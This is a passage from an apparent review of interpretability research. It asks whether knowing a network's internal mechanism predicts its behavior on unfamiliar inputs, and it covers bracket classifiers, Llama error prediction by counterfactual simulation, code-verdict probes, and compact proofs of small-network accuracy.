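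The attention patterns in the table may explain why. Every new string ends at a depth of zero, so a sign-matching head favors the positions without violations. If it passes on information from those positions, a badly nested string will look more like a correct one. This is only a guess, because nobody has traced what the heads pass on. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are useless leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made these heads more common. Disabling one head at a time and substituting average attention patterns both gave the same result, so it does not depend on the details of the ablation.

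A head's role can also change between familiar and new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on new ones. This may be why the reversal disappeared when heads were sorted by their behavior on familiar strings, and disabling either kind tended to weaken nesting. An accurate description of what these heads do on familiar strings would therefore have been wrong about many of them on new ones.

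The effect of ablating a component on familiar strings was a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Forcing attention to be even reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed behavior on new strings substantially. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have backup methods that compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

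*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the bracket experiment to challenge the view that only interventions can explain a network's behavior. In the later paper, the group calls its position instrumentalist, meaning that it judges a description of a network by its predictions. That standard is reasonable for forecasting, but someone repairing a network would need to know that removing a sign-matching head helps, and the head's correlation with nesting suggests the opposite.

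Ablation scores can mislead even when the kind of input stays the same. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for four language tasks, including name-tracking. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the full network on further prompts of the same kind. Geng and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to the altered signals that a circuit receives when the rest of the network is ablated. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of the 100 persistent reversals they selected. However, their measure of agreement also relied on ablation, so a circuit that did better on it need not be closer to the network's real mechanism.

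### Predicting how networks form questions

In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues report a second experiment with 79 larger transformers, which turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should move "does" to the front. It could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule). These were always the same word in the training sentences. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main clause's is "does", so only the hierarchical rule gives the correct question.

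The networks had the same design and essentially differed only in their random seeds. All of them were perfect on familiar sentences. In 59 of the networks, at least one head in the first three layers gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Judging from the reported figures, about 45 of those 59 leaned towards the hierarchical rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The presence of such a head predicted this leaning with a useful but modest AUC-ROC of 0.76 on networks left out of the fitting.

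This signal is even further from a mechanism than the violation-tracking heads. In a familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it could support either rule. The translation neuron that might detect either doctors or men is ambiguous in the same way. Examining one network would not reveal which rule the head supports. The researchers learned that the head was informative by comparing many networks whose behavior on new sentences they could check.

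Disabling the heads changed performance on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and the networks remained perfect on familiar ones. Unlike the sign-matching heads, these heads did not counteract the behavior they predicted, but the networks did not seem to depend on them for it either.

### A predictor for image models

Internal signals other than attention can also be useful. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use such signals to warn of failure before anyone understands its cause, much as doctors use blood pressure. They studied image classifiers, treating the network's internal values for each picture as a point, so that the pictures in a class form a cloud. Among networks trained on one small set of classes, those with more compressed clouds tended to be less useful for recognizing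 new classes, even when their accuracy on the original classes was similar.

Chou and colleagues then tried this on public models released with both older and newer weights. The newer weights always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, their training data. To compare the two sets of weights on nine other datasets, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its internal values. Choosing weights by the shape of the clouds on ImageNet was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all the models.

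That contrast makes the clouds look more informative than they were. Among the models where the clouds gave a clear result, they favored the older weights for all but one. By the accuracies that Chou and colleagues report, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. Nobody would have known beforehand to follow that rule, so the clouds did provide guidance, but they added little beyond the general fact that the older weights usually did better in these models.

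The signal was also useful only for some kinds of unfamiliar input. When the researchers kept the original classes and corrupted the images with noise or blurring, accuracy on clean images was the best predictor. A signal that works for new classes may therefore be a poor guide to behavior under other changes, and without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to predict where the signal will stop working.

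### Simplified networks that stop matching the original

Before Li and colleagues' experiments, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) raised a related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Researchers often make a network easier to study by keeping only the most prominent patterns in its internal values. Friedman and colleagues built simplified versions of a network in this way and compared them with the original on unfamiliar inputs.

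Friedman and colleagues mainly studied two-layer transformers that predicted the next symbol in text made of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the correct closing bracket, the second layer had to attend to the most recent bracket still open. The researchers simplified that layer in several ways. One version reduced the queries and keys to the few directions along which they varied most. Another sorted them into clusters and replaced each with the center of its cluster. Both simplifications were calculated from 1,000 training strings. A third version needed no data because it gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

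A simplified version of the network, reduced from 32 directions to four, matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone using the simplified version to predict the network's behavior would therefore have expected errors that the network did not make.

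The simplified version that put all its attention on one position erred in the other direction. It matched the original closely except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original got about 75% of its closing brackets right and the simplified version did slightly better, so a forecast based on the simplified version would have been too optimistic.

When the simplified networks failed, they often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. A matching bracket's depth is always even when the depth being matched is even, and odd when it is odd. This distinction stood out strongly in the keys and queries, so the simplifications kept it, but they lost some of the finer differences between depths. With eight directions, the simplified network still failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The discarded directions accounted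 for little of the variation on training strings, but the network needed them for harder ones.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks that completed computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one head at a time changed predictions more often in the new languages, especially where the network had to repeat an earlier word. For one head that seemed to help with this copying, the simplified version matched the original's prediction 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

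There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because nearby text often indicates which bracket comes next. In another task, which turned instructions into commands, simplified networks also worked well on new combinations involving the verb "jump", although there was a small gap for longer sequences. A close match on familiar inputs therefore shows that a simplification has kept what those inputs require, but not whether other inputs depend on the details it discarded.

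Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied the same problem in language models using two newer tools. These were sparse autoencoders, like the one in the study of GPT-2 and "the keys", and transcoders, which produce a similar list of features for what an MLP computes. Researchers fit both to a sample of text, which gives each feature a direction in the space of the model's internal values. On different text, such as financial filings, the model may rely on other directions, so the features describe its computation less well.

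Lim and colleagues adjusted the feature directions using about 2,000 internal values recorded on the new text. They then removed the 32 features that appeared most important for each prediction. If a description is accurate, removing these features should sharply lower the model's score for its answer. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the adjustment increased this drop in GPT-2 small from 0.737 to 0.963 on their scale. For a sparse autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B, the drop increased only from 0.789 to 0.794. Misaligned directions are only part of the problem, since correcting the alignment without refitting the individual features made the GPT-2 result much worse.

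The adjustment requires first running the model on the new kind of text. Researchers can use it to improve an explanation of inputs they already have, but not to predict which unfamiliar inputs will make the old explanation fail.

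## Predicting which of Llama's answers will be wrong

Li and colleagues used attention to predict how a bracket classifier would treat a whole class of strings, but people who use a language model usually want to know whether one particular answer is right. The probability the model assigns to its answer is a simple guide, since an answer at 0.99 is usually more likely to be right than one at 0.55. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the model's mechanism is a better guide when the prompt changes. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters.

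### Finding a step of the computation

In one of their tasks, Llama has to say whether a price falls within a range. Suppose the range is $5 to $10 and the item costs $7. A simple procedure would make two checks:

- lower check: is the price above $5?
- upper check: is the price below $10?

The answer is "yes" if both checks are true and "no" otherwise. Huang and colleagues took this account from earlier research on another language model, Alpaca. To test whether a network follows such a procedure, researchers use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. Here, the detailed model is the network, where changing one internal value changes the values computed from it. The two-check procedure is a correct summary if each check corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part affects the answer in the same way as changing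 the check.

Researchers make these changes with interchange interventions. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares the method to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies one variable from one run into the other, and lets the altered run continue. If the variable does what the programmer thinks, the altered run should finish with the answer the copied value implies.

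Both checks are true for the $7 item, but the lower check is false for a $3 item with the same range. Copying the lower check from the $3 run into the $7 run should therefore change the answer from "yes" to "no". A $12 item serves as a control. Its answer is also "no", but only because it fails the upper check, so copying its lower check should leave the $7 answer at "yes". If the answer changed anyway, the researchers would have copied more than the lower check.

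A network has no labeled variables to copy, and a single check may involve many internal values. Huang and colleagues therefore searched for a subspace, a small set of directions in the space of internal values, that carries one check and nothing else. Let b be the list of values at some layer and position in the $7 run, and s the corresponding list in the $3 run. The intervention replaces b with

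b + QᵀQ(s − b)

The rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one, so multiplying a list by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along them. The new list matches the $3 run inside the subspace and the $7 run everywhere else. Training adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, until the altered runs give the answers the two-check procedure predicts. The researchers trained Q on 10,000 pairs of prompts that Llama had answered correctly. They located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

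Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that produce the predicted answer. High accuracy shows that the subspace can control the answer, although Campos and colleagues note that an intervention may work through a route the network does not normally use.

### Transplanting a value from the new prompt

Counterfactual simulation uses the same operation to judge a new answer. It assumes that Llama gets unfamiliar prompts right when it follows the procedure it used on familiar ones. The method has four steps:

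1. Run Llama on the new prompt, and record its answer and the contents of the subspace.
2. Choose a familiar prompt that Llama answered correctly, and work out what the answer should become if the variable took its value from the new prompt.
3. Run Llama on the familiar prompt, replacing the contents of the subspace with those from the new prompt.
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts, and count how often the expected answer follows.

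With k familiar prompts, the score is

score = (1/k) Σᵢ [expected answer i = actual answer i]

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The familiar prompts differ in many other ways, so a value that Llama computed clearly should determine the answer in nearly all of them. An unclear value will be outweighed by other information in some. In the name-tracking task, for example, the variable is the position of the name that appears only once. If that name comes second in the new sentence, transplanting its position into any familiar sentence should make Llama give that sentence's second name.

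The score depends on how clearly Llama computed the variable, not on whether it computed it correctly. Suppose Llama clearly represented a £3 item as costing more than £5. That wrong value would then determine the answer in every familiar prompt, and if the researcher had worked out the expected answers from Llama's own reply, the score would be perfect. The method can therefore detect only errors that come with an unclear value. For name-tracking, Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come either from Llama's reply or from the new sentence. Taking it from the sentence amounts to already knowing the right answer, so the near-perfect scores on that task call for some caution.

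Their other method, value probing, takes less computation because it requires no extra runs of Llama. The researchers fit a linear classifier on familiar prompts to distinguish the variable's possible values, using only the contents of the subspace. On a new prompt, the score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any value.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with output confidence, which they calculated as the average log-probability of the tokens in Llama's reply:

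confidence = (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

They tried four versions, using either the opening tokens or only those containing the answer, each at two temperatures. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. They also trained ordinary linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones using Llama's internal values, usually at the last token of the prompt. The probes did not use information about what those values do.

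### Five tasks, ten altered prompts

Besides price ranges and name-tracking, the tasks were naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions from a broad exam called MMLU, and pretending not to know the Harry Potter books, which meant not revealing the source of a passage from one of them. The researchers altered each task's prompts in two ways without changing the task. The altered prompts were out-of-distribution relative to the ones on which the researchers had located the variables, but not necessarily relative to Llama's training data. The drop in Llama's accuracy ranged from one percentage point, when the Harry Potter passages became longer, to 27 points, when the name-tracking sentence became a short story followed by a question.

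Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUC-ROC scores for seven of the ten alterations. For each alteration, it shows the best version of output confidence and the best version of simulation.

| Task | Alteration | Output confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
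| Name-tracking | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities | Labels in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities | Examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Simulation was the best method on eight of the ten alterations, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table makes output confidence look better than it would be in practice, because a user would have to choose one version in advance, and the temperature that worked best on familiar prompts was often not the best on altered ones.

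On familiar prompts, simulation had no general advantage. In the price task, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and simulation 0.907. Changing the currency symbol reduced the probe's score to 0.627, but simulation still scored 0.856. The probe had evidently relied on something that correlated with right answers in the original prompts but not after the symbol changed. Even a probe trained at the location of the price checks fell to 0.693, so training at the right location did not prevent the drop.

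The city task shows most clearly how the methods respond to a harder change. Llama saw two example cities with their countries before being asked about a city elsewhere, and the researchers varied the country the examples came from. With Vietnamese examples, Llama was right 89% of the time, and output confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. With Surinamese examples, Llama was right 72% of the time, and the best confidence score fell to 0.739 while simulation stayed at 0.931.

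On the longer Harry Potter passages, output confidence scored 0.931 and simulation 0.860, but confidence scored only 0.626 when it was measured on the opening tokens instead of the answer tokens. The methods were also close on multiple-choice questions. Confidence was slightly ahead on the original questions, at 0.810 to 0.785, and simulation was ahead by a similar margin when a misleading extra option was added. Huang and colleagues attribute these close results to how little of the mechanism they knew. Their variable was the position of the option Llama chose, which questions about algebra and international law have in common. Simulation can therefore test whether Llama firmly selected an option, but not whether it has the subject knowledge the question requires.

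Simulation also depended on some knowledge of how Llama phrases its replies. With the altered currency symbol, simulation scored 0.856 when the researchers compared the "yes" or "no" found in the reply. When they used the probabilities of the first tokens, it scored 0.624, slightly worse than output confidence.

### A flag, and an incomplete contest

These results are good evidence that internal values with a known role can remain informative when other signals fail. They are weaker evidence that the mechanism lets anyone forecast Llama's behavior, because simulation can flag a likely error only after running Llama on the new prompt. The researchers also chose alterations they had already seen reduce Llama's accuracy.

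A flag would still be valuable if it worked where nobody knew the right answer. In the price and name-tracking tasks, a few lines of code can find the right answer and compare it with Llama's, so nobody needs the method there. These tasks are useful for testing the method because their mechanisms are well understood. The method is needed more for exam questions, where its advantage was small. Huang and colleagues hope that tools that propose mechanisms automatically will make the method easier to apply, and they argue that even a partial mechanism can help.

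Huang and colleagues compared simulation with output confidence and with other internal signals, but not with an obvious alternative, a predictor trained on features of the question. Comparisons are probably harder when the price is close to either end of the range, so the distance to the nearer end might predict many of Llama's errors.

Later studies suggest that this omission matters. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted, before models generated any of the answer, whether they would solve math and coding problems. For one small math model, a probe on internal values scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a simple predictor based on the words in the question. But for a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on coding problems, the word-based predictor scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81.

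Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others too. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each of three models' errors from the internal values of a different model reading the same question. On the full test sets, this usually worked about as well as using the model's own values, because any two models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions. On questions that only one of two models got right, a model's own values gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Much of what a probe extracts from Llama may therefore be information about the question, which is available without access to Llama.

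### The same methods on computer code

Campos and colleagues independently tested both methods on a harder problem. They asked two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then to state in one word whether each program was correct. The models' accuracy, averaged over correct and faulty programs, was between 57% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers found a subspace that controlled this verdict and used it to predict when the verdict was wrong.

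They changed the inputs in two ways. In one test, they fitted each method on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and applied it to programs in another. In the other, they transferred each method between contest puzzles and practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUC-ROC scores.

| Model | Method | New language | Puzzles to practical tasks | Practical tasks to puzzles |
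|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Output confidence | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Value probing | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss | Output confidence | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss | Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss | Counterfactual simulation | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
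| gpt-oss | Value probing | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

When the programming language changed, the two methods based on the verdict's subspace did best on Qwen3-Coder. Value probing beat the best of the other methods by a small but statistically significant average of 0.042. On gpt-oss, neither method had a significant lead. Moving from puzzles to practical tasks made both methods worse than guessing on Qwen3-Coder, and no method was reliable in both directions on either model. That move is a more demanding test than Huang and colleagues' because it changes what the programs have to do, whereas they kept each task's structure the same. A deployed system would often face this kind of change.

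The subspace itself was useful for Qwen3-Coder. In the language test, value probing scored 0.70 to 0.75 in this subspace, but only 0.48 to 0.61 in random subspaces of the same size. Running the full simulation was no better than reading the subspace directly. But even on Qwen3-Coder, most of the benefit came from identifying problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. When the researchers compared verdicts on different programs for the same problem, all the trained methods, including the ordinary probe, scored about 0.62.

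In some layers of gpt-oss, the subspace determined whether the model answered "yes" or "no" but contained almost no sign of whether that answer was right. Interchange interventions in those layers produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, yet value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58 when the language changed. Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama, where some early layers strongly controlled the answer but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that Llama computes these early values easily whether or not it answers correctly. A variable may pass every test of its causal role and still be useless for finding mistakes if the mistakes arise at another step.

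### Errors in the shape of the computation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to recognize faulty steps in Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning, an approach that doesn't require knowing the mechanism beforehand. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which gave them a list of features for each step, and graphed which features influenced which others. They then trained the classifier on summary statistics of each graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

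| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier, trained on the same task | Graph classifier, trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| School word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.62 |

The classifier predicted errors much better from the graphs than from output confidence when it had been trained on errors from the same task. Otherwise, it usually did worse than the best simpler method. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy, so the classifier could learn several kinds of error but needed training examples of each. The statistics it uses describe the shape of a computation without identifying what any part does, so they may be closer to the attention patterns in the bracket classifiers than to a known variable such as the lower price check.

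Individual features were sometimes easier to understand. When Llama evaluated (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), it correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier marked the step as faulty, and the researchers traced the warning to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. After they set that feature to zero, Llama added the remaining 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This plausibly explains one mistake after the fact, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

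Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured something closer to what simulation relies on. They identified the word most prominent in a model's later layers just before it answered, then strengthened or weakened that word's internal signal until the answer changed. Wrong answers changed more easily. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's right answers withstood a change about three times as large, on average, as its wrong ones. Across three models and five sets of questions, the size of the change needed distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.56 to 0.75. Many wrong answers were also hard to change, as one would expect if a model can clearly compute a wrong value.

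### What the AIMO challenge asks entrants to predict

Researchers can also predict how well a model will perform overall when its inputs change. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) did this for 48 image classifiers. They extracted a circuit for each class of object and scored each classifier on how similar its circuits stayed across styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and how much they differed between classes. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a new style, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure that uses internal values instead of circuits. The score could help someone choose a classifier, but it doesn't indicate which pictures the classifier will get wrong.

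The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a competition that Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, proposed for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, combines the two aims. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed on altered versions:

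- 0 if it fails on most of them
- 1 otherwise

The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant information and inserting typos. They can have large effects even on strong models. GPT-5.2 solved one problem on every attempt in its original form but on only 60% of attempts after rewording. The organizers planned a hidden test set of about 240 cases, combining 30 unpublished problems with at least eight models. They scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026, and a workshop for later that month.

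This is much closer to a forecast than anything in the Llama study, because entrants have to predict the model's success on altered problems from the original one. It also proved hard in the organizers' early trials. On a sample from one model, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, a probe on internal values predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned reached 69%. Both figures varied by several percentage points between parts of the sample, so the difference between them is uncertain, but the results don't support the idea that reading internal values is better than measuring confidence.

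The rules allow entrants to use a model's weights, internal values, token probabilities and any other statistics of its behavior. Each entry has up to an hour per problem on a machine with eight large processors. The rules also seem to allow an entrant to reword the problem in several ways, run the model on each version and count the failures. That would be behavioral extrapolation, and it might win without revealing anything about how the model reasons. An entry based on a mechanism would have to beat this method to show that using the model's internals had helped.

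## Small networks whose behavior can be derived or proved

In the Llama study, researchers knew one or two steps of a long computation, but in a very small network they can sometimes work out nearly every step and calculate from the weights which inputs the network will get wrong. These small networks are the most favorable case for predicting behavior from a mechanism because their tasks have exact right answers and researchers can check most of what they claim.

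### A network with ten weights

One network in ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, has only ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to pick the smaller. Its choice depends on the sign of

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

It picks x₁ if Δ is positive and x₀ if Δ is negative. a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they vary from region to region of the input plane, and ARC worked out these regions from the weights. In the regions around the line x₀ = x₁, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Elsewhere, the sign of Δ is always right.

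The network can therefore fail only when the two numbers are within about one part in 2,000 of each other. ARC measured accuracy on numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, for which every direction in the plane is equally likely. The error rate should then be about

1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

which is very close to the rate ARC measured. ARC does not make clear whether it did the calculation before the measurement, but the calculation uses only the weights. Estimating such a low rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of trials.

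The formula also covers inputs far outside the usual range. The network has no constant terms, so multiplying both inputs by 1,000 multiplies Δ by 1,000 and leaves its sign unchanged. Apart from rounding errors, the network must therefore give the same answer for 1,000 and 2,000 as for 1 and 2. Someone who had only seen its answers on small numbers might guess this but could not be sure.

### Proving accuracy without running every input

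In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the mechanism of larger networks to prove a minimum accuracy. They trained one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on an average of 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

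The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. The hardest case should therefore be a sequence such as 50, 49, 49, 49, but even there 50 receives 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. Copying is not fully reliable for numbers below about 7. This could cause errors only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 10,000.

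A proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the program can never overstate the accuracy of any network of this design. The simplest program runs the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the number of inputs grows so quickly with sequence length that the researchers could only check sequences of up to four numbers this way.

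A shorter proof uses the network's structure. Attention takes a weighted average of what each number in a sequence contributes, and an average cannot be worse than the worst value in it. So if the network outputs 50 for sequences such as 5, 5, 50, 12 and 20, 20, 50, 12, it must also output 50 for 5, 20, 50, 12. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which lets the program treat many small numbers as a group.

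| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The network's actual accuracy is the same in every row, so the guarantees fall only because the proofs leave more undecided.

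Shorter proofs lose accuracy because they assume the worst about whatever they do not calculate. Suppose a score is the sum of f(x, y) and g(y, z). Checking every combination of x, y and z is slow, so a proof may find the minimum of each part separately:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min f(x, y) + min g(y, z)

This is always true, but the two minimums may require different values of y, in which case they cannot occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced the problem by moving most of the dependence on y into one of the two parts. Without this change, the bound in the last row fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

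Small unexplained errors cause the same problem on a larger scale. The network's attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and one direction in that product is about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that direction approximates the product very well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing. The errors mostly don't build up in the real network, but nobody has a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is none.

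These proofs make predictions about sequences without requiring anyone to run the network on them. They do not test the mechanism on a different kind of input, since the training data came from the same 16.8 million sequences. But the mechanism did carry over between networks, since the researchers studied one network closely and then applied their proofs to 150 others with different random starting weights.

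If a network gets 1,000 random test sequences right, one can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99.7%, which is higher than either of the shorter proofs can show. A proof offers certainty and can cover rare inputs that a sample would miss. But a bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences undecided, and a rare failure could be among them.

### What a failed proof can reveal

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, with a tight bound indicating accuracy and a short proof indicating simplicity. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs this way to settle a disagreement between two earlier groups, which had described different mechanisms for small networks that combine rearrangements. Given two rearrangements of five objects, the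 network must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that unified the other two, and built an idealized network that followed it exactly. For each input, they calculated how far the right answer's score led the others in the idealized network, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized network's. If the lead is larger than this maximum difference, the real network must also be right. The idealized network is so symmetrical that running it once gives the lead for every input. Checking a real network this way took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input.

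The method proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but almost no accuracy for about half of them, although essentially all 100 performed perfectly. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not fit their explanation, a mismatch that accuracy alone had not revealed. For example, some lacked part of the structure that makes the idealized network symmetrical.

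One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network. It had passed a set of intervention experiments, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from them on a network that the explanation could not fit. Passing such experiments is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have used looser estimates than necessary.

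*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to an MLP in a network that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. It treats each neuron as a rectangle whose width and height come from the network's weights, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. The aim is to bound the MLP's behavior from its weights without evaluating it on every input, using computation that grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

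### Sums with long chains of carries

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. The model produces the answer from left to right, so it has to determine the highest digits first. A person adding on paper works from right to left, passing each carry along.

For a typical answer digit, the network's three attention heads each examine a different place. One head finds the sum of the two digits in the place itself. Another detects whether the next place to the right sums to at least ten, which produces a carry, or to exactly nine, which would pass one on. The third detects whether the place after that produces a carry. The researchers propose that the MLP then combines these results:

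digit = (s + c₁ + n₁c₂) mod 10

Here s is the sum of the digits in the place being computed. The other three variables are 0 unless a condition holds: c₁ is 1 if the digits in the next place sum to at least ten, n₁ is 1 if they sum to exactly nine, and c₂ is 1 if the digits in the place after that sum to at least ten. "Mod 10" keeps only the last digit.

This rule allows a carry to pass through one nine but not two. In 555 + 446, the units produce a carry that has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds:

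| Place | Digits | Sum | Rule above | Single carries only | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 6 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the thousands digit, n₁ is 1 because the hundreds digits sum to nine. But the tens digits also sum to nine, so c₂ is 0 and the rule doesn't carry a 1 into the thousands place. It gives 0001 instead of 1001.

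The network does fail on this sum, but with a different wrong answer. A sequel, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that the one-layer network answers 0901. That answer follows from a simpler rule, in which a place receives a carry only if the digits immediately to its right sum to at least ten on their own. But this rule would also get 45 + 55 wrong, and the first paper reports that the network usually handles such sums well. The prediction from the mechanism was therefore right about which kind of sum fails but wrong about the answer the network gives, and the two papers do not quite agree on what the network computes.

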